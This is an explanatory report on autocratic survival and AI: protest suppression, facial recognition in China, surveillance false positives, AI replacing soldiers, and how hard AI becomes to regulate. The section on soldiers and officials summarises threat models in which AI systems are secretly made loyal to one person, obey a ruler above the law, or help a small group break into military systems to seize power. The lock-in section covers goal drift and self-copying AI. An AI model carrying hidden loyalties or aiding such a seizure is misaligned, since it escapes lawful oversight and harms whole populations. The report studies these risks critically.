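The Iranian regime has continued to punish the protesters. By July, dozens of prisoners linked to the protests were under sentence of death, according to Ilves. In August, *Five January protest detainees face execution in northeast Iran* (Heidarkhani, 2026) reported that five more people in and near Mashhad had received death sentences or were at risk of them. President Masoud Pezeshkian told the UN General Assembly that terrorists and Israel's Mossad spy agency were responsible for the January killings, but victims' relatives deny this (La Marca, 2026, *Massaker-Opfer in Iran*).

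### What follows a coup

Madagascar's protesters needed soldiers to remove the president, but many coups happen without protests. According to Svolik's figures, cited by Kim, coups by regime insiders removed more than two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by irregular means between 1945 and 2008.

Some scholars have argued that coups can open the way to democracy. In *Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (2016), George Derpanopoulos, Erica Frantz, Barbara Geddes and Joseph Wright found that coups in autocracies were sometimes followed by democracy, but more often by a new autocracy, along with more state violence.

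Public pressure may improve the odds that a coup leads to democracy. Dahl and Gleditsch argue that splits within the elite can promote democratic change when the public is also mobilizing, whereas coups without that mobilization are more likely to strengthen autocracy. But protesters may not be able to hold the officers to their promises. After an uprising in Sudan, the army removed President Omar al-Bashir in 2019 and agreed to share power with civilians until elections. In 2021, after the crowds that had forced the agreement had gone home, the army took back full control.

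### Foreign force, Syria and Venezuela

Foreign governments have a poor record of imposing democracy. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten found that when a democracy overthrew another country's government, that country became no more democratic, on average, than similar countries left alone. The exceptions tended to have favorable conditions, such as wealth and earlier experience of democracy. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Downes argues that foreign-imposed regime change also makes civil war more likely. The old army may scatter with its weapons, and the new leader has to please both a foreign patron and his own people, who often want different things.

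Syria's regime fell to an insurgency, but foreign governments strongly influenced when it fell. Bashar al-Assad had survived the civil war with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. By late 2024, Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Insurgents led by Ahmed al-Sharaa began an offensive on November 27, and Assad's army put up little resistance. He fled on December 8, ending his family's 54-year rule.

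In Syria the whole regime fell along with its leader. In January 2025 the new authorities dissolved the ruling Baath Party, the army and the security agencies, and made Sharaa president. A different group now made the decisions, under different rules. But V-Dem did not count the country as a democracy at the end of 2025, so the autocratic spell continued under a new regime.

US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most of the senior officials who had governed with him kept their posts. Under Geddes and colleagues' rules, this was a change of leader within the same regime, as in Egypt after Sadat's assassination. It would arguably be a regime change if the United States had taken over the main decisions, as President Trump suggested when he said that it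 would run the country.

María Corina Machado, Venezuela's democratic opposition leader, returned to the country on October 25, 2026, after at least seven failed attempts in the preceding months. Diamond counts her return as a possible turning point. It gave the opposition a leader inside the country but did not itself remove Maduro's former colleagues from power or give voters a chance to do so.

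## What AI changes for autocratic rulers

The autocrats who fell in the past had needed many people: informers to learn who was organizing, soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders, and citizens to work and pay taxes. If AI makes some of these people unnecessary, past failure rates may overstate how often autocracies will fall in future. Economists have measured one such effect in China, where they studied how facial recognition affects local unrest. Most claims about AI replacing soldiers, officials and workers are forecasts, and no government has yet replaced them on the scale predicted.

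### Finding opponents before they organize

In the village example of Kuran's theory of revolutions, everyone ended up protesting because one neighbor joined Anna. If the police had identified Anna at her first protest and jailed her, the neighbor would have had nobody to join. With facial recognition, the police can identify her from a camera image and don't need an informer who knows her.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from news articles. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms.

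Local police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes AI's effect on unrest hard to measure, because the places that buy the most AI also have the most unrest.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around the problem. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain affects whether a prefecture has unrest too. They compared how much favorable weather raised unrest in prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition technology and in those that had bought little. An extra standard deviation of the technology cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. An equivalent increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras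 cut it by half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. But police forces that bought more AI may have improved in other ways. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error in the main model that runs from roughly zero to about half.

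The study by Beraja and colleagues is good evidence that facial recognition suppressed some local unrest in one country, China, up to 2020. It doesn't measure whether AI lowers a regime's failure rate. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the study left out national-level events, which are more likely to threaten the regime. The researchers say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

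They also found that government spending on repression helped improve the technology. Within two years of its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many were for commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, which could help rulers in countries without their own AI industry.

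### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that engineering cannot remove a basic limit on surveillance. A system that predicts who will cause trouble gives each person a score, and somebody must choose the score at which the police act. Lowering that score catches opponents the police would otherwise miss, but it also catches more innocent people, whose treatment creates new grievances.

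False positives are a severe problem because dissidents are rare. In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch nine or all ten of them, but it will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged people is a real threat.

Better AI could reduce the number of false alarms by lowering the rate at which the system wrongly flags innocent people, so Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. The table changes only that rate in their example.

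| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Real threats among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

A government can also check people more than once. If a second system of the same accuracy judged the 10,000 on independent evidence, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them. A third would reduce that number to about one, and nearly all of the ten real threats would remain on the list. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that checks by human analysts create a backlog, though this is less of a problem if AI can read thousands of files at once. But the evidence would have to be independent. If a man looks suspicious because his brother borrows his phone, three systems that rely on phone records will all make the same mistake.

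Their other arguments don't depend on the accuracy figure. People who know which signals the police look for will avoid them, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a system trained on last year's behavior becomes less reliable. Hiding from the police also makes it harder for an opposition movement to attract new supporters, who can't find it as easily. Local officials also distort the data. They may suppress alerts when their superiors want stability and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance.

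Kuran's work suggests a further limit that more data about individuals would not easily overcome. The villager who joins once six others are protesting may have no plan for his messages to reveal, because his behavior depends on what other people do first. AI may therefore be much better at finding organizers than at predicting how many people will follow them.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can help the police confirm the identity of a known suspect. The technology Beraja and colleagues studied mostly does this, so the two works conflict less than their titles suggest. They disagree more about what surveillance does to a regime over time. Beraja and colleagues think AI can entrench an autocracy, while Anastasopoulos and Lian think it leads to cycles of tightening and sudden loosening.

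Their main example of such a cycle is China's health codes, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the Covid-19 pandemic. Errors forced some people to quarantine, and they had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from traveling to a protest over frozen savings. Anger at Covid controls set off demonstrations in several cities that November, and the government abruptly relaxed the rules on December 7.

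The episode shows that a heavily monitored population can still protest in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about prediction, because the health codes were meant to find infections and the Henan officials deliberately misused them. The government changed its policy without giving up any power, and it later detained some of the protesters.

How much false alarms harm a ruler may depend on who suffers them. Covid controls affected nearly everyone in China. In Xinjiang, by contrast, a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects data on the Uyghur minority, whose members have little power to retaliate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that investigators found the police chose whom to detain using simple rules, without machine learning, and that the warning signs included arbitrary ones such as changes in facial expression.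 A ruler willing to lock up many innocent people from one group doesn't need an accurate system.

Surveillance could also affect how often rulers make the kind of mistakes that Treisman found behind most democratizations. Better information might have warned some of those rulers that their support was collapsing. But people who believe the government sees everything will hide their opinions more carefully, even if the surveillance works badly, and a ruler may then mistake their silence for loyalty. No one has reliably measured either effect yet.

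### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A ruler who knows about a protest still needs people to stop it, as the different outcomes in Bangladesh and Iran suggest. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways this dependence restrains governments. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the communities they come from risks a revolt by its own forces. Officials have a less visible influence because they decide how strictly to apply a law. Replacing these people with machines would weaken both restraints.

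Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, examines how AI could help a small group seize power. A coup today needs some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside, but with enough automation the plotters might need neither. A head of state could insist that military AI systems put his orders above the law, perhaps during a war, when there is little time for checks. The head of an AI company could secretly build systems that are loyal to him and have them build the same loyalty into later systems, including those the army buys. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to design weapons or break into military systems. A coup could succeed even if most of the army were still human, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units could not intervene.

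These are forecasts. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI will outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyberattack, and several of their scenarios also require that armies have already deployed fully autonomous weapons widely.

Armed robots that obeyed only a sitting dictator would protect him from mutinous troops and ambitious generals. But anyone who could alter their software might turn the whole force against him at once, whereas someone plotting a coup with human troops has to win over officers one by one. Svolik's point that a ruler must arm the people who protect him would then apply to engineers, suppliers and the few officials with access to the controls.

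Individual dictators might therefore lose power to insiders as often as they do now. But coups already tend to produce new autocracies, and a new ruler with the same robots would have even less reason to share power with the public.

Regimes born in revolution tend to have unusually loyal security forces, so their durability gives some idea of how much that loyalty could matter. Obedient machines might let an ordinary dictator buy some of the loyalty that revolutionaries gained by fighting. If his regime became as durable as theirs, its median life would rise from about 12 years to more than 60. That probably overstates the effect, because machines would not give him a united party.

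Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This suggests that the technology replaced only some police work, and officers still had to make the arrests.

An army that uses AI can also keep its people but rely much less on their judgment. Israel's army has used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza as targets. The army says that analysts check whether each target meets the legal criteria. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was male. If these reports are right, the possibility that people will refuse orders can stop restraining a government well before it replaces any soldiers.

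Governments could restore some of that protection. Davidson and colleagues recommend that military AI obey the law, that armies buy it from several suppliers, and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. They wrote these proposals for democracies, and a dictator would have little reason to adopt most of them. His generals might still demand separate suppliers and shared control, for the same reason that allies in Svolik's theory want a ruling council, but they would have to do so while they still had human troops to bargain with.

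### Citizens' work and taxes

Strikes have helped bring down rulers because governments need people to work. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this need also makes governments treat people better. States that depended on skilled workers, taxpayers and conscripts had reason to build schools and extend political rights. The paper names South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where such investment helped lead to democracy within two generations. If AI did most of the work, the state could tax the profits from AI and would lose much less when citizens went on strike.

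Acemoglu and Robinson's model leads to a similar conclusion, because an elite that AI had made safe from revolt would never have to share income or power.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this future to the "resource curse", in which a government that gets its money from oil or minerals has less reason to educate its people or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil eventually runs out and still needs people to manage it.

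However, the record of oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both countries received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend more on their people when they fear a revolt.

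The argument about taxes therefore depends on the argument about soldiers. A ruler with plenty of AI revenue might still pay for schools and hospitals if his people could threaten him, as happened in Oman. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and armed drones to remove that threat, so they don't think other rulers would follow Oman's example.

Oil money did not save the Shah of Iran in 1979 or Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Iran's oil workers were a small part of the population, but their strikes helped bring down the Shah. A state that got its revenue from AI might likewise depend on a small number of technicians and power-station workers, at least until machines could do their jobs too.

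An autocracy that relies on AI might depend on foreign suppliers. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that a handful of firms, chiefly Nvidia, dominate the production of advanced chips. An autocrat who replaced his workers and soldiers with imported hardware would become more vulnerable to an export ban, much as earlier dictators were vulnerable to losing a Cold War patron. This risk is smaller for a country that can make its own chips.

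*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose influence, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. A long interruption could leave a government still needing many of its citizens. Partial automation may also increase the bargaining power of the workers machines can't yet replace, because everything else would stop if they stopped working.

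### Rule without an end

Even a secure dictator eventually dies, and his successors may dismantle his system, as Franco's did in Spain. Some researchers think AI could let a dictator prevent this.

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human could keep an institution faithful to its original goals for millions of years. Its founders would store their goals in AI systems and keep many exact copies in different places. Other AI systems would do all the institution's work. If a new situation made the right decision unclear, the institution could follow the judgment of a fresh copy of the original system, whose goals would have had no chance to change.

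MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a ruler could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing his workforce with new copies of it. They compare this to the way constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries, although the AI copies would also do the regime's work.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest majority votes as a further safeguard. Suppose each AI system has a 1% chance of drifting from its goals, independently of the others. The chance that at least two out of three have drifted is only about 0.03%. But if all three are copies with the same hidden flaw, they will drift together and the vote won't help.

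The proposal works only if somebody first solves the problem of making AI reliably pursue the intended goals, which Finnveden and colleagues say nobody has done. The institution must also be too strong for any outside power to disrupt. They imagine one that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up, or one that already dominates everyone else. An ordinary dictator with powerful neighbors would not meet this condition. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that such an institution is feasible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to build it.

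The historical record is little help in judging these claims. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly chance of failing of about one in 1.4 million. That is roughly 16,000 times lower than the rate for revolutionary regimes, about 1.1%, and they are the most durable group discussed so far. No study of past autocracies can support an extrapolation that large. But past failure rates can't refute the forecast either, because every regime in the data depended on people who aged, died and changed their minds.

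A dictator's heirs might keep power for an extra generation with AI that was only fairly reliable, while a longer extension would require much more. The outcome would then depend largely on whom the machines obeyed after the dictator died. Juan Carlos could have used such machines to protect Spain's transition to democracy if they had obeyed whoever was lawfully in charge, but he might have been unable to reform the state if they had followed Franco's recorded wishes.

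### The same tools in democracies

Leaders without autocratic power could also use these tools. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems. Three were from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, and the others were Lavender, the Xinjiang police platform and Sfera, a facial-recognition payment system in the Moscow Metro. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current use, looking for features that help a government coerce people or escape oversight. They expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same ones in both.

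Authorities commonly used data for something other than its original purpose. Moscow introduced the Sfera system to make paying fares easier. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. They also arrested past protesters ahead of major holidays, when no new protest had begun.

Checks on users were also weak. In the United States, Flock Safety supplies cameras that read license plates in more than 6,000 cities. Police must record a reason for each search, but investigators found that many were too vague for a useful audit. In Britain, police using facial-recognition vans had wide discretion, and their procedures varied between deployments.

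The comparison doesn't show that these systems are equally dangerous everywhere. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left features that prevent it for later work. They also chose systems with enough public information in English, and six cases can't show how common a feature is. One of their cases suggests that institutions matter. Amsterdam tested a system for detecting welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, and shut it down. It is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled.

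The findings are most relevant to backsliding leaders, because opponents have often removed such leaders before they became full autocrats. A leader who inherited working cameras and linked databases could start monitoring those opponents sooner, because he would only need to change the rules on who may search the data. A network like Flock's might be harder to take over, since businesses and neighborhood associations own much of the data. But federal agencies can already get around some state limits on using that data through informal sharing with the police.

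## Whether AI becomes harder to regulate as it spreads

Amsterdam's officials could easily shut down their fraud-detection system because they were still testing it. Removing Flock's license-plate cameras from American cities would mean persuading thousands of police forces and private owners to give up something they already use and have paid for.

People who want early regulation expect AI in general to become harder to restrict as it spreads into work, government, infrastructure and people's habits (embedding). If they are right, there is a regulation window, a period in which governments could still impose effective limits whose consequences they would accept. How soon governments should act then depends on how fast AI becomes harder to restrict and how much they would learn about its harms by waiting.

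### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments could control a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that scholars often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his advice on escaping it. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct and keeping alternatives available. He was wary of projects that need a lot of capital, take years to build and depend on specialized infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations. Large AI data centers share these features.

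Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners who feared shortages built extra power stations, consumers used the extra electricity, and the growth in demand seemed to prove the planners right. Something similar could happen with AI. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that data centers' power demand will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030. AI could account for about 70% of capacity by then. Companies that build on this scale will need customers and will have a strong reason to oppose rules that reduce demand.

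*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, because people may discover AI's harms only after it is running in critical infrastructure. But it also notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable.

History supports that point. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law professor Edward Parson notes that regulators often lag behind a technology and then catch up, as they did with pollution from cars. He attributes the differences between cases to how well regulators understand a risk and how easily they can control it. When a new machine causes harm in a familiar way, such as by burning fuel, regulators already know what to limit. The risks of nuclear power are harder to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent organizations run the plants, and almost everyone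 accepts that they need strict controls.

Parson puts AI among the hardest cases because the term covers many activities whose effects depend on how people use them. His reasoning also suggests that some parts of AI are easier to control than others. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, which makes training somewhat like nuclear power. But after a model is released, millions of people can use it in ways its developers never considered.

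### How switching becomes expensive

Economists use the term path dependence for cases in which early choices shape later ones long after the original reasons have gone. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways. George Stephenson built early lines to the width of the horse-drawn coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes still use that width, although most engineers have favored a broader one. None of the original equipment survives, but the width has lasted because new trains and track have had to fit what was already in use.

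The economist W. Brian Arthur identified four conditions that make a technology harder to abandon as more people adopt it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, summarizes them, and all four plausibly apply to AI:

- **Set-up costs.** A hospital that has paid to connect an AI system to its records would have to pay again to replace it.
- **Learning.** Staff get better at using the system, and its makers get better at improving it.
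- **Coordination.** The system becomes more useful as suppliers and customers adopt compatible ones.
- **Expectations.** Buyers choose the system they expect others to choose, which helps make the expectation come true.

A simple version of Arthur's model shows how quickly changing course can become harder. Suppose companies choose between an AI system that outside inspectors can examine and a closed one that they can't. At the start, half the companies value the closed system at 10 and the inspectable one at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each system's value rises by 1 for every ten companies already using it.

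While the two systems have equal numbers of users, a government could persuade every new buyer to choose the inspectable one with a subsidy of slightly more than 2. Once the closed system is more than 20 users ahead, even companies that originally preferred the inspectable one will choose the closed one. When the lead reaches 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 12. Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo this kind of lock-in.

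A government could require the inspectable system, but companies would then bear the cost and have more reason to fight the law. Parson notes that the benefits of a new technology tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to come later and fall on the public. The people who gain are therefore easier to organize than those who may be harmed.

Pierson thinks path dependence is often stronger in politics than in markets. A bad policy has no competitor to replace it, voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, and most political institutions make change difficult. People in authority can also rewrite the rules to increase their own power, so a small advantage may grow into a large one. But the same reasoning applies to regulation. Companies and officials would adapt to an early AI law, and a badly designed one could be as hard to remove as the technology.

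Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with a clearly inferior product, because somebody could usually make money by getting buyers to switch. Their best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which earlier writers had treated as a case of lock-in to a bad design. The studies they cite found that the rival Dvorak layout was at most 2% to 6% more efficient, too little to cover the cost of retraining typists.

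Governments that leave a widely used AI system alone may have lost the ability to restrict it, or they may think it does more good than harm. A similar caution applied to long-lived autocracies, some of which may have been sturdy from the start. Puffert replies to Liebowitz and Margolis that buyers of a new technology can rarely foresee which option will turn out best. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument also offers little reassurance about harm to outsiders, since sellers may earn nothing by preventing it.

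### Barnett's closing window

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to stop the development of more advanced AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which campaigns for an international halt to such development. The paper considers whether major governments could still impose a halt if they later decided that the risks were unacceptable, so its argument doesn't depend on whether one is needed now.

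The regime Barnett has in mind would ban training any model with more than a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, governments would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research into ways of training powerful models with less computation or on scattered chips. Each country would let others verify that it was complying. People could keep using existing AI systems that were not catastrophically dangerous.

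Barnett concentrates on training models because that is much easier to detect than running them. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train a leading model, but can then run it on a few. If somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to watch even very small clusters. Ordering the developer to delete it would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help someone build a more harmful successor.

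Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, sorted into four groups, and rates how hard each of the 15 would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Evasion of chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that become dangerous by running for longer | Training spread across many small clusters; failure of restrictions on research | |
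| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing AI that can operate and copy itself without people | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; refusal to allow international verification; weak enforcement |

More efficient algorithms would undermine the regulatory regime by reducing the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. If a training run needs 10,000 chips today, ten chips could do the same job in the same time after a little over six years at the slower rate, or less than two at the faster rate. A government can inspect a building that holds 10,000 chips, but it has little hope of finding every set of ten, and it can't make researchers forget a published method.

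All five changes that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse involve the advance or spread of technology. Barnett rates the influence of AI companies, the closest thing on the list to an entrenched interest, as reversible, and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. On Barnett's account, governments could therefore lose their chance to restrain AI even if no company lobbied against them and no voter objected.

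The political obstacles could still be harder to remove than these ratings suggest. Barnett thinks company influence and society's dependence worsen each other's effects. A government might easily resist a company whose products few people need, but not one that manages its hospital records and army logistics.

The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they apply to an unusually demanding kind of regulation. Barnett accepts that the analysis is less relevant to rules based on legal liability or on companies' reports on their own safety practices. A court can hold a bank responsible for a discriminatory lending system without knowing where every AI chip is. Governments could therefore lose the ability to ban large training runs and still be quite able to regulate AI in banks, schools and police forces.

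Some of the opportunity to regulate AI that Barnett describes remains. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. The United States and the Soviet Union also set a precedent for international inspection when they agreed to intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. But this also means nobody can show how near these points are, or that the world hasn't already passed some of them. That uncertainty is a better argument for light precautions than for burdensome ones. Most of Barnett's immediate proposals are fairly modest: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report their models' abilities, and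 starting talks between the United States and China.

### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese AI. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that companies were adopting Chinese models because these were cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American ones.

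The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it.

The chairmen estimate that replacing AI models "can take months of work". They think tracing the models is harder than finding a piece of equipment, because companies can modify and rename them and build them into other products. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen as warning that removing the models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but the foreword gives those costs when describing the pattern set by earlier foreign technology.

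Many companies could manage months of work to switch models. A company that replaced a Chinese model with an American one would also still depend on AI, so the example is little help in judging how hard it would be to limit AI itself. It may even be evidence that companies are less attached to particular models than Arthur's conditions would predict.

The chairmen's evidence on model releases is more worrying. They describe a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that the US standards agency identified as the most capable at cyber operations of any open-weight model yet released. A user could strip away its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The model may not be catastrophically dangerous in Barnett's sense, but no government can now recall every copy, even if few businesses depend on it.

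### Europe's delayed rules

The European Union's AI Act tests whether a government that starts early can carry out its plans. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the EU published the final version in July 2024. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the law applies in part and will take full effect only in 2028.

The EU had planned to apply the main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to an amendment (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment delays the duties for eight categories of use until December 2, 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Requirements to tell people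 when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026.

This delay is only weak evidence that AI becomes harder to regulate as it spreads. Companies that already used AI to screen job applicants had reason to welcome the delay, but a law that was costly to follow would have drawn complaints even if few companies used AI. The Commission also said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the amendment gave companies more time without fixing this.

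The same amendment made other parts of the law stricter. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announces a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. Philip Haynes writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the amendment also extends restrictions on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Legislators acted against these tools even though they were already widely available.

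The difference may be that few respectable businesses depended on nudifier apps, while many companies had an interest in postponing the high-risk duties. This would fit Parson's view that a technology becomes difficult to control as more groups acquire an interest in it. Enforcement is a separate problem, because a government can order an app store to remove an app but can't easily stop someone from running a downloaded model at home.

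### Lobbying, new laws and public opinion

Barnett expects AI companies to become richer and more powerful, and to lobby against restraint as they already do against existing proposals. They might also use their systems to persuade the public. Barnett cites one case in which an AI company appears to have funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics.

The AI industry's political spending is already large. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes strict AI rules, began in 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The spending shows how much the industry cares about regulation, but it doesn't show how often the industry gets its way, since companies that were sure of winning would have less reason to spend so much.

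One of its main aims in the United States has been federal pre-emption, a national rule that would override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing new ones.

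States continued to legislate during this dispute. In September 2025 California required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December. Governments can evidently still pass AI laws despite some industry opposition. But these laws mostly require companies to disclose information, which burdens them much less than a limit on what they may build would.

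Americans became more worried about AI while it was spreading quickly, contrary to what a simple theory of embedding would predict. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned.

That makes new restrictions easier to propose, but people who worry about AI may still want to keep the tools they use. Many drivers want less traffic but object to a charge on their own cars. Barnett thinks medical advances or AI companions could increase support for further development, and job losses or misuse could reduce it. A better way to test embedding would be to follow the same people for several years and see whether those who came to rely on AI became less willing to accept specific limits on it.

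### The case for waiting

Even if AI becomes harder to control over time, early rules may do more harm than good, partly because they can target the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by the risk of their uses. ChatGPT appeared the next year, and the Council and the Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Parson gives the example of attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which scientists got around by changing their methods slightly. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) notes that some early efforts to regulate cyberspace also went too far. It adds that AI mostly affects activities that jurisdictions already cover, which suggests that governments have some basis for regulating it.

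Early rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. A $1 million audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only a ten-thousandth for one that earns $10 billion. The EU's amendment simplified some duties for smaller organizations. Barnett's plan would instead restrict small buyers by limiting how many AI chips they can buy directly and encouraging them to rent computing from large data centers. This would make chips easier to track, but would also leave more of the industry dependent on a few cloud companies.

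Another objection is that governments may abuse the powers they acquire. Barnett's regime would require chips that constantly report their location, and might include regular interviews with researchers about their work. A government could use the same records to find out what its critics were doing with AI, much as Moscow's police used the metro payment system against protesters. Under Barnett's plan, other countries would check whether a government was secretly training advanced AI, but those checks would not show whether it was mistreating its own citizens.

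*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that governments should sometimes act on incomplete information, because the harms of delay often multiply while those of acting early often only add up. Whether they should act early in a given case depends on how likely the danger is and how well an early rule would work.

Suppose a rule would cost 10 now, and a late response would cost 60 if the danger turned out to be real. If the early rule were certain to work, it would be worth adopting whenever the chance of danger was above 10/60, or about 17%. If there were a 50% chance that the rule had the wrong target, it would save only 30 on average when the danger was real, and the threshold would rise to 33%. If delay also doubled the cost of a late response to 120, the threshold would fall back to 17%.

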